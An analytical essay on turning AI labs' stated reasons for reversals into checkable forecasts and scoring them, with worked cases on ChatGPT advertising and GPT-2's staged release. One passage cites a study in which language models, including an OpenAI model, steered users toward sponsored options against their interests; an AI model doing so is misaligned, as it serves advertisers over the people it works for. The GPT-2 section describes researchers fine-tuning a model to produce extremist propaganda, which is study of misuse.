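# Scoring the predictions implied by AI labs' stated reasons for reversals

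## Why a stated reason can be checked like a forecast

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a profit-making arm in 2019. Its leaders said they needed more money because advanced AI had turned out to require far more computing power than they had expected. As OpenAI later put it, "we simply wouldn't be able to raise enough money" as a nonprofit. That reason implies a prediction, as of 2019, that donations would fall short of what the work required. The company's justification for changing its form depends on whether that prediction was right.

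Many explanations for a change of course take the form "we must do X because Y will happen." People can often see later whether Y happened, so they can check the explanation against events. A reversal occurs when an AI lab (an organisation that builds advanced AI systems) departs from a position, commitment or practice it had stated publicly. The stated reason is the justification the lab puts on the record, and the implied forecast is the claim about the future that must be true, or at least likely, for that reason to work. Some implied forecasts are counterfactual claims, which are about what would have happened had the lab acted otherwise, and nobody can observe that directly. The fundraising example is partly counterfactual, because anyone can add up the money OpenAI raised after 2019 but not the money a pure nonprofit would have raised.

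Checking forecasts avoids, at least at first, an argument about motives. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a long statement of the company's plans in February 2023, readers could not agree on whether he meant it. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a blog commentary, compared the statement to an oil company's promise to act on climate change at some later date, and asked whether the people who wrote it were lying or were honest but biased toward waiting by their income. In the comments under a repost of OpenAI's text, one reader believed that Altman was sincere about the dangers. Another cited the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Rereading the statement won't settle the question, and outsiders rarely get the internal emails or sworn testimony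 that might. People can also be wrong about their own motives. But public records usually show whether criminals misused a model by a certain date, or how much capital a company raised.

The main limit is that a forecast's accuracy does not prove whether the lab was sincere. A lab's leaders may honestly expect a disaster that never arrives. They may also pick a convenient prediction to cover a decision they made for money, then see it come true, through luck or because it was also the obvious prediction. Scores can still make sincerity somewhat more or less likely, given assumptions about what an honest lab and a dishonest one would each have said. But they more directly measure how well the stated reason predicted the future, which matters the next time the same lab asks for trust on similar grounds.

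### The labs, and one document

Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. From 2019 it operated through a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI became famous after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2025 the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation (PBC), which has ordinary shares and whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, governs the PBC and initially owned 26% of it, according to OpenAI.

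Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it has depended much less than the other two on selling access to AI models. In 2023 it began publishing its Llama models with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models.

Former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021 with AI safety as its declared focus. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI cited it as an example when announcing its own plan to become one.

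Altman's statement "Planning for AGI and Beyond", dated February 24, 2023, unusually gives reasons for several reversals at once. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines there as AI systems "generally smarter than humans".) It is a post on the company's website, written as "we", and is neither a contract nor a binding policy. Altman thanked ten people by name for reviewing drafts, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who then sat on OpenAI's board. The main text defends releasing successive systems early, while a footnote gives the reasons for abandoning the nonprofit-only structure and the original idea of releasing everything openly. Altman gave no probabilities and hardly any dates; about the only one is "later this year", for a promise to say more about independent audits. Longterm Wiki's copy of *Planning for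 AGI and Beyond* shows that OpenAI has since added a note, dated October 28, 2025, warning that the post's description of the company's structure is out of date.

### Earlier attempts to check justifications

Altman observed in the same post that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already measured how wrong experts tend to be in politics and economics. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes how he recruited some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, all anonymous volunteers, and asked them questions with checkable answers, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the project ran for almost 20 years and the experts made about 28,000 predictions. A review of Tetlock's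 later book, *Superforecasting*, gives the number as 82,361. Both figures probably describe the same data, since many questions had three possible answers and the experts judged each one.

The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a mechanical rule that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many kinds of evidence and hedged their claims did slightly better than guessing, while those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than chance. Experts were often overconfident. Roughly 15 percent of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened. Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events experts were 90 percent sure of happened only about 70 percent of the time.

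Tetlock also asked experts to explain their failed forecasts, and he listed their excuses in *Expert Political Judgment*, his 2005 book on the study. Some said their forecast had depended on a condition that was never met. Some blamed a shock nobody could have foreseen. Others said they had been right but early, or almost right. For example, someone who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could point out that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because an error in the other direction would have been worse. Experts whose forecasts had come true found these arguments less appealing. Those who had been wrong changed their minds less than their own earlier statements implied they should.

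Any of these excuses may be true in a given case, as when a forecast fails only narrowly. But an expert who can use all of them after the fact can never be shown to be wrong. Gardner and Tetlock therefore propose that advocates in a policy debate state beforehand what outcomes they expect and what would get them to say "I was wrong." AI labs have seldom done this when announcing a reversal, so anyone who wants to score them has to reconstruct those terms later.

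Tetlock's volunteers had no product to sell, and anonymity protected their reputations, yet they still performed close to chance. One wrong forecast from an AI lab is therefore about what we should expect even from honest people. Evidence that a forecaster's interests influenced its forecasts would have to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from errors that repeatedly favor the forecaster. Indifference to accuracy may be another sign. Gardner and Tetlock retell a story about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a military statistician in the Second World War and found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

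*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares the direct costs that government agencies predicted for 28 regulations with the costs that later studies measured. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of 3. For the rest, the estimate was accurate or the evidence did not allow a judgment.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson explained their method in an earlier working paper covering 25 rules, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999). They consulted more than 50 experts to find candidate rules and kept only those with both an agency forecast and a fairly detailed later study. They counted an estimate as accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's error range, or within 25 percent of its single best number. They had to drop several rules that experts had recommended as clear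 proof of over- or underestimation, because nobody could find detailed figures for what those rules had cost.

Half the rules cost less than predicted, largely because they removed less pollution than expected, so the benefits were smaller too. Unforeseen technical improvements also helped. In one case, the estimate was that a strict limit on a chemical residue would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers adapted and destroyed three. Padded estimates do not seem to be the main explanation, since the two main federal agencies underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it.

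Harrington and colleagues found no sign that those two agencies systematically understated costs, although some critics had argued that regulators would, since they have an interest in regulating. They left industry forecasts out of the test because companies facing regulation have a motive to exaggerate, but they cite a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett that included some. In that study, the US Environmental Protection Agency's forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26 percent too low to 156 percent too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. If that holds up (the data were crude), industry did err in its own favour, but mostly by exaggerating an error the regulator was also making. An error that suits a forecaster is weak evidence of bias until someone has checked how a party with less at stake did on the same question.

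A forecast can also change its own outcome. Suppose an industry predicts that a new rule will ruin it and wins a delay. Engineers use the extra time to find cheaper methods, and the rule takes effect at modest cost. The prediction then looks like a false alarm, though it might have been nearly right if the rule had taken effect immediately. Even the "actual" cost depends on an assumed baseline, because no one can observe what would have happened without the rule.

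An honest estimate can also become a deception over time. Harrington and colleagues, drawing on the historian David McCullough, describe the French attempt to dig a canal through Panama in the 1880s. The engineers honestly underestimated the cost because their experience at Suez had misled them. When the real scale of the task became clear, the company's leaders refused to revise the figures because they feared the share price would collapse.

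Promises that companies make to win approval for a merger are even closer to the AI cases, because the forecast helps the forecaster get something specific it wants. *The Union Pacific/Southern Pacific Rail Merger* (Breen, 2004) tests such promises. It is a merger retrospective, a study of a completed merger, by an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 1995 the two large American railroads told regulators that combining would produce $583.8 million a year in operating benefits once they had fully integrated. Regulators cut the figure to $534.3 million and approved the deal in 1996. In the summer of 1997, congestion around Houston spread into delays across the western United States, which lasted into 1998. Operating expenses rose from 79.1 percent of revenue in 1996 to 95.4 percent in 1998, although the plan was for them to fall by about four points. Yet by 2001 the merged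 railroad reported savings of $679 million a year, well above what the companies had promised.

Anyone scoring that promise in 1998 would have called it a failure, but by 2001 it looked like a success. The score also depends heavily on who supplies the numbers. The $679 million figure came from the railroad, whose lawyers chose which documents to give Breen, and Breen did not know what else existed. Breen gave the figure some credit because department heads normally had their budgets cut by whatever savings they reported, so they had little reason to inflate them. The regulator had meanwhile turned down a California agency's request for a full study of whether the benefits had materialised.

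T-Mobile's promise about its merger with Sprint, a rival phone company, went worse. Its chief executive, John Legere, wrote in 2019 that the deal would be "jobs-positive from day one", and called this a fact as well as a commitment, according to Vice's *T-Mobile Promised Its Megamerger Would Create Jobs*. In *Delivering On Our Promises*, Legere (2019) cited the company's record after an earlier merger as a reason to believe the new plans. By 2023 T-Mobile had 9,000 fewer employees than before the deal, according to Techdirt's *T-Mobile Simply Lies When Pressed About 9,000 Lost Jobs* (2023), an openly hostile article that relied on a count by the news site GeekWire. Union leaders had predicted losses of 15,000 to 30,000. Each side's error favored its own interest, but the unions only overestimated the losses, while the company predicted gains. How many jobs Sprint would have cut without the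 merger is unknown.

While bidding for the chocolate maker Cadbury, the American food company Kraft said it believed it could keep open the Somerdale factory, which Cadbury had planned to close. After winning the bid, Kraft announced that the factory would close after all. A committee of MPs thought this was either incompetence or a "cynical ploy", but wrote that they could "neither prove nor discount" either conclusion. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Business, Innovation and Skills Committee's Report* (2010) reprints the passage.

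The Takeover Panel, which polices British bids, asked whether Kraft honestly held the belief and, separately, whether it had a reasonable basis for it. According to *Kraft rapped for Cadbury takeover*, Kraft argued that public information about the closure and its own experience of closing factories gave it a reasonable basis. The Panel accepted that the belief was honest but found it unreasonable because Kraft did not know the details of Cadbury's phased closure, according to the law blog Corporate Law and Governance (2010). For outsiders judging an AI lab, reasonableness is often easier to assess than honesty because it depends on what people could have known when the lab made its forecast, much of which is public.

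## How to turn a reason into a forecast and score it

AI labs give their reasons in speeches, blog posts and footnotes, and almost never state them precisely enough for two people to bet on. The scorer has to supply precise terms afterwards, and should choose ones that a defender of the lab would accept as fair. The procedure has six steps.

1. Copy the exact words and the date, from the lab's own publication if there is one. Journalists shorten what executives say, and companies edit their web pages.
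2. Separate claims of fact from value judgements. That broad access matters more than profit is a preference, and no later event can refute it. That advertising will pay for broad access is a claim of fact.
3. Write each factual claim as a forecast with a resolution criterion, which is the observable event and date that decide whether it came true. Stated reasons often bundle several claims, and a bundle is less likely to hold than any one of its parts. Five independent claims with a 90 percent chance each have only a 59 percent chance of all being right.
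4. Note what people could have known on that date. The Takeover Panel's question about Kraft, whether it had a reasonable basis for its belief, belongs here.
5. Gather the outcomes, preferably from people with no stake in the lab.
6. Give one of four verdicts, and note the timing separately.

A forecast "came true" if the event happened by the deadline. It "did not come true" if the event had not happened by then, even if it happened a month later. It "partly came true" if only some of what the lab described happened, or if it happened on a smaller scale or for a shorter time than a reader would have taken the lab to mean. A claim "cannot be scored" if no observable event would settle it or if only the lab holds the evidence. This label does not imply that the lab was wrong.

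The scorer records timing separately because "right but early" is a convenient excuse that is sometimes true. With a 1998 deadline, the scorer would mark the forecast of Union Pacific savings "did not come true" and note the later date when the savings arrived. Readers can then decide how much the delay matters.

Each case ends with a scorecard, a table with one row per forecast. Each row lists the criterion, the verdict, the timing and, where the wording supports one, a numerical score.

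### Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone with many forecasts averages their scores. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is roughly the score of someone who knows nothing.

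The formula rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on what they state, and it is smallest when p equals q. Shading the number in either direction makes the expected score worse. (This assumes that the forecaster cares about the score. A company that is raising money may care more about something else.)

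The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. As with the Brier score, lower is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. But the logarithmic score penalizes confident errors far more. If an event does not happen, raising the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic score from 2.3 to 4.6. A forecast of 0 or 1 that turns out to be wrong gets an infinite logarithmic score.

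Labs rarely state probabilities, so the scorer has to infer one from the verb. Someone who expects an event presumably thinks it more likely than not, and someone close to certain would usually say it "will" happen. A range from 0.6 to 0.9 seems to cover most honest uses of "expect". The range is a convention, and others could defend slightly different endpoints.

| Probability read into "expect" | Brier, event happened | Brier, event did not happen | Logarithmic, event happened | Logarithmic, event did not happen |
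|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

If a lab said it expected something that did not happen, its Brier score is 0.36, 0.56 or 0.81, depending on whether "expected" is read as a probability of 60%, 75% or 90%. All three are worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by treating the outcome as a coin flip. The scorecards use Brier scores because logarithmic scores are even more sensitive to the choice of probability. They give no score when the verdict is "partly came true", because the formula needs an outcome of 1 or 0, and entering 0.5 would make a judgement look like an exact measurement.

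A warning that a product "could" cause harm is harder to score than a statement that the lab "expects" harm, because the warning isn't necessarily wrong if no harm follows. But what the lab did about the risk may imply a minimum probability. If C is the loss from holding the product back and H is the loss from the harm, holding it back is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is above C/H. Outsiders can seldom estimate either loss well, and for a large enough catastrophe the threshold is so low that almost nothing could count against the implied forecast.

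A Brier score alone doesn't show skill, because anyone can get a nearly perfect score, close to zero, by forecasting that the sun will rise. Aidan McLau made one of the few AI predictions with a number attached. In 2024 he gave a probability of 0.6 that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven prize problems in the 24 years from the start of the prizes to the end of 2024, which suggests a base rate of about 0.04 a year. A forecaster who gave that base rate as the probability would have scored 0.0016, much better than McLau, although base rates from slow decades can badly mislead people about a field that moves as fast as AI.

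A critic who addressed the same question on the same date is a better comparison, if there is one, because the lab and the critic faced the same uncertainty, though the lab usually knew more about its own models. If the critic also used words instead of a number, the scorer has to convert them with the same table. A single miss proves little, because someone who says 0.6 should be wrong four times in ten. No lab has published nearly enough forecasts of this kind for anyone to measure its calibration as Tetlock measured his experts'.

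### Difficulties

The most common problem is vague wording. People have graded loosely worded AI predictions for years, mostly in blog posts, and their grades show how they handle the vagueness. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, evaluated twelve predictions about 2025, including McLau's. Only one was graded simply "Correct". It was a forecast by the AI critic Gary Marcus that no system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks. The other grades included "Partially correct", "Mostly false", "Likely false" and "False, but close". "Partially correct" went to a bet that AI developers would mostly stop using Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training. A rival algorithm had become popular and two prominent models used it, but that isn't enough to say developers had "mostly" stopped using Adam.

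These grades are sensible, but they combine whether a forecast came true with how far off its timing was, and it is better to record the two separately. For example, "False, but close" went to a prediction that a model as good as OpenAI's o3 would fit into a certain amount of memory by the third quarter of 2025. By Taylor's reckoning, a Chinese model of similar ability arrived in the fourth quarter. A scorer who recorded timing separately would mark that forecast as false and about one quarter early, without having to decide what "close" means.

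When a lab's claim is vague, the best approach is probably to list the plausible readings and choose the weakest one that would still justify the reversal. A stronger reading could attribute to the lab a claim it didn't make. If two readings pass this test but lead to different verdicts, the scorer should report both.

Reasons that lack a deadline are nearly as common. Sometimes the decision implies one. If a lab says it must act now because something is coming, that thing should come too soon for the lab to have waited without much loss. Otherwise the scorer has to pick a date and check whether a somewhat earlier or later one changes the verdict. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) goes through a 2021 essay with its author, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had foreseen the American restrictions on selling chips to China but put them in 2024,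 two years after they began. That forecast was good for a reader who wanted to know whether the restrictions were coming, but useless to a chip company planning its 2022 sales.

One claim in the same interview needed to be split before it could be scored. Kokotajlo had predicted a flood of AI propaganda, ending with rival political groups using separate technology by 2026. He told Collier that he had basically missed on this, but that the propaganda might be as influential as he had feared without anyone noticing, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. Both remarks can be right, because the groups did not end up on separate technology, and the influence of hidden bots cannot be scored. He also said that his claims about chip factories had not been quantitative enough to judge properly, although he felt he had been too optimistic. Collier called them right in direction,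 because companies were building new factories, though later than predicted. But the essay also predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, and it got worse.

Counterfactual claims are the hardest to score. The scorer can give an ordinary verdict on the observable part, such as the money a lab did raise. For the rest, the scorer can look for a natural comparison, such as a rival that made the opposite choice or a country where the lab delayed the change. Such comparisons are usually weak because labs differ in so many ways. If nothing better turns up, the verdict is "cannot be scored", and the scorer should name the evidence that would have settled the claim.

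Some warnings lead people to prevent the harm they predict. Before the year 2000, engineers warned that computers would misread the new date, and companies spent years repairing their software. Little went wrong, and people still argue over whether the repairs worked or the danger was small. One way to find out is to look at what happened where people ignored the warning. Several countries that had spent much less on repairs also had few serious failures, which counts somewhat against the warning, although those countries also benefited from software that others had fixed. To test a lab's warning in the same way, a scorer should ask whether anyone did what the lab refused to do, and what happened to them.

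A lab can make some other claims true through its own actions. T-Mobile decided how many people it employed, so its promise of more jobs was partly a statement of intent. Keeping such a promise is evidence of reliability, but little evidence of how well the company foresees anything else. Breaking one is more informative because the company has fewer outside events to blame. The scorecards include a verdict for these claims but normally no Brier score.

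Lastly, whoever writes the criterion usually knows how things turned out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Taylor graded this "False in the relevant sense" and said that the number of lines, for example, is not a relevant metric. Taylor may well be right about what matters, but Amodei had not said whose code he meant or how to count it, and a grader who chooses the measure afterwards can get almost any answer. Ideally, someone who does not know the outcome would write the criterion, but such people are hard to find when the company is famous. The next best protection is to take the criterion from the lab's own words, try an alternative, and say so when the choice between them decides the verdict.

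There is also a selection effect. Taylor notes that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, so their poor record does not carry over to forecasters in general. Labs also select which of their reasons to publish, and presumably prefer those that sound good.

### A worked example: advertising in ChatGPT

At Harvard in 2024, Altman called advertising a "last resort" business model and said mixing it with AI was "uniquely unsettling". Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) dates the talk to October, though press accounts disagree about the month. Altman's dislike of ads, which he called a personal bias, is a value judgement. But he also made a factual claim, hedged with "sort of somewhat", that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service.

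When Altman called ads a "last resort", he was stating a position rather than promising that OpenAI would never use them. Outsiders also had plenty of notice that the position might change. eWeek's *OpenAI's CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It 'Last Resort'* (2024) reported that the company was already considering ads that December. Search Engine Land reported that Altman later said he loved the ads on Instagram and that OpenAI could probably make an ad product that was "a net win to the user".

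OpenAI announced the reversal on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Fidji Simo, its head of applications, wrote that the company would test ads in the United States on its free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. The stated reason was that more people could then use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". Five days later at Davos, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave much the same reason, saying that the company's mission was for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026).

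On the weakest reading, Simo claimed only that some people would use ChatGPT without paying. Hundreds of millions already did, so this could not justify introducing ads. On the strongest reading, she made a counterfactual claim that free users would face fewer limits than they would have without ads. On a reading between these two, she predicted that OpenAI would loosen the limits on free use, which anyone can check. Simo gave no deadline. A deadline of December 1, 2026 allows ten and a half months, which seems fair for a benefit she presented as the purpose of the change.

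OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on August 6 that free and Go users would get unlimited text chats starting the following week. The offer was still in place in the autumn, with separate limits on images, file uploads and voice, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) points out that free accounts get only the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, but the forecast came true because it was about limits. A six-month deadline would have expired three weeks before the change.

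If the January wording amounts to "expect", the Brier score is between 0.01 and 0.16. That is good, but a simple forecast from OpenAI's past behavior does about as well. OpenAI had widened free access before it had any ads, for instance when it gave free users GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone who expected that pattern to continue and gave it a probability of 0.8 would have scored 0.04.

Whether ads paid for the looser limits is a separate question. OpenAI did not mention advertising in its August 6 announcement, and it offered unlimited chats to free users in general, apparently including those in countries where it did not yet show ads. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year and credited them with helping to keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users. NYU Stern Center for Business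 and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) cites leaked company documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. So ads did contribute, but fairly little, and OpenAI might have loosened the limits without them.

The NYU center linked the reversal to that projected loss. This rival account of OpenAI's motive implies almost the same forecast, because a company that sells ads earns more when free users chat more. The August change and the speed of the expansion therefore do little to show which explanation is right. *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that the expansion had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers by October. The loss could also have turned ads from a last resort into a necessity, although Simo described the company's subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong".

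A rival without ads might help show what would have happened without them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists Anthropic as committed to keeping Claude ad-free as of May 2026. If Claude's free-tier limits had loosened just as much over the same months, ads would look less necessary. But the two companies have different customers and costs, so even a clear result would not settle whether ads were needed.

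Simo also published five principles for advertising, which contain more forecasts. One was that OpenAI would always offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them. In the autumn, Plus and Pro still had no ads, according to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for users. OpenAI's guide for advertisers gave the same rule in November. Free users could also refuse ads, but then got fewer messages and no image tools. OpenAI decides both how much advertising to show and how much access users lose by refusing it.

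In the January announcement, OpenAI also said that during the test, ads were "not eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics", such as health, mental health and politics. It repeated this in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) on February 9, when the ads began, and added that it would expand as its safeguards matured. In April, while still calling the program a pilot, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice, according to the revision history of its *Ad policies*. It revised these policies seven times between April and November. The November version still kept ads out of political conversations and those about a user's own sensitive health condition. It also let approved American advertisers sell products such as health insurance, medical tests and personal loans.

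An outside count of ads in ChatGPT does not show that OpenAI broke its current, narrower rule. The marketing-software company SE Ranking, which sells a product for tracking ads, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in July and found ads on 28.69 percent of those in its healthcare category, compared with 25.94 percent of all prompts. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* explains that these were shopping questions, not conversations about someone's illness. Still, a reader of the January wording would not have expected ads beside medical advice by the spring, so this forecast partly came true. Someone who scored only the protection of sensitive personal conversations could fairly say that it held, at least on paper.

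OpenAI's most important claim was that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says ads run on separate systems and advertisers cannot alter responses. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave when a company's interests conflict with a user's, and most of the models favored the company's interests in many of the situations. GPT 5.1, an OpenAI model, brought up sponsored options that disrupted a purchase in 94 percent of cases. The study used constructed scenarios rather than ChatGPT's live ads, so it shows that the danger Altman described in 2024 is technically real, but not that OpenAI has let it happen. To test that, independent researchers would have to put the same questions repeatedly to matched accounts with and without ads, and check whether advertisers' products did better in the answers given to accounts with ads. *Understanding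 the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees the ads, not whether they affect answers.

The only evidence on user trust comes from OpenAI. It reported in March that ads had not affected its trust measures and in August that those measures remained strong, but it gave no figures either time.

| Implied forecast, January 16, 2026 | Resolution criterion | Verdict | Timing | Brier score |
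|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free users will face fewer usage limits | OpenAI loosens its published limits by December 1, 2026 | Came true | August, about seven months later | 0.16 to 0.01 |
| Ads will make those looser limits possible | Comparison with a ChatGPT that has no ads | Cannot be scored | None | None |
| A paid plan will stay free of ads | Plus and Pro carry no ads up to December 1, 2026 | Came true | Held so far; the promise has no end date | None, since OpenAI decides |
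| Ads will stay away from sensitive or regulated topics during the test | OpenAI's published rules exclude them throughout | Partly came true | Full rule held until April | None |
| Ads will not influence answers | Independent comparison of answers with and without ads | Cannot be scored | None | None |

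## OpenAI's warning that GPT-2 would be misused

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could often continue for a page in coherent English, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. AI researchers usually published their trained models at the time, and OpenAI had initially intended to release everything openly. For GPT-2, it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

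In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the stated reason was concern about "malicious applications". OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" people using such models in four harmful ways:

- to generate misleading news articles
- to impersonate others online
- to automate abusive or faked posts on social media
- to automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

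Outsiders had some notice of the change, because OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

"Imagine" is an even weaker verb than "could", and no later event can refute a claim that uses it. The decision implies more than the wording, because holding back a model for a few months makes sense only if people would otherwise have misused it or if the delay was useful for something else. OpenAI did give another reason for the delay. It knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it believed that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications.

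The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying the lab was "not sounding the alarm" yet but that this might change "if we have two or three more years of progress". Counted from the announcement, that puts the deadline between February 2021 and February 2022. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Clark gave a shorter deadline for a weaker claim, that the technology needed "one or two years" to mature and he thought it could then be used for disinformation or propaganda.

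Two outsiders commented that week on the same question, and their views can be compared with OpenAI's. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that he was less worried, because "You don't need AI to create fake news" when people can easily do it themselves. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy lab at Berkeley, made a stronger prediction than OpenAI. She told the BBC that bad actors would certainly use AI to produce convincing fake articles and that the debate should be about the platforms that spread them (Lee, 2019, *Researchers create 'malicious' writing AI*).

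### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which means publishing a model in steps of increasing size or access and watching for harm between steps. It had released the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in February. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Meanwhile OpenAI shared the larger versions privately with four research partners, two of which produced most of the outside evidence on misuse.

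Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether people believe what GPT-2 writes. In their first study, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI noted in August that a person had chosen some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a real disinformation team would work, so the 72 percent reflects the work of a person and the model together.

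Their second study removed the person from the process. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the release, includes the design as an appendix. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

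| Model size (parameters) | Average credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although 19 readers gave the largest model's story a perfect score and 14 gave one to the second-largest model's. Several readers suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written the story. One reader complained that the text described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. In a later article for Brookings, the research team reported that readers could spot grammatical and factual errors in such texts and still find the texts believable.

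The researchers ran the surveys one after another, starting with the 355-million-parameter model, so some of the difference might come from who happened to answer each time. A more basic limit is that the surveys measured only whether GPT-2 could fool readers, while the warning also depended on whether anyone would use it to do so.

OpenAI drew different conclusions from the two studies. In August it said the evidence that synthetic text convinces people made it more cautious. In November it said the credibility scores made it more inclined to release the largest model, because the increase from the 774-million version seemed small. That comparison is reasonable but limited, because OpenAI had itself released the 774-million version three months earlier. If a lab compares each model only with the last one it released, small increases can add up to a large one.

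Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism studied deliberate misuse. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a narrower set of texts) to produce one version for each of four ideologies: right-wing extremism, Marxism-Leninism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed the last sentence of the answer back in three times, and joined the results. They did this about 50 times per version.

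The output mostly matched the chosen ideology and quickly picked up its vocabulary. But the right-wing model also produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of its source texts, the manifesto of the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, quotes such arguments to rebut them. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognize, though the sample was small. So by November 2019 researchers had shown that a group with some technical skill could make propaganda with GPT-2.

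OpenAI also looked for people misusing GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, but those people seemed to know little about machine learning, and there was no sign of anyone writing code to misuse the model. They attributed the discussion, which had died down by mid-May, to the media attention that followed OpenAI's announcement, so the warning may have briefly interested some potential misusers in GPT-2.

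Within nine months, OpenAI concluded that the threat from less skilled actors was "not as immediate as we previously thought", an unusually plain admission of a forecasting error. It added that its method could not detect skilled criminal groups or states, and that several governments had experimented with language models.

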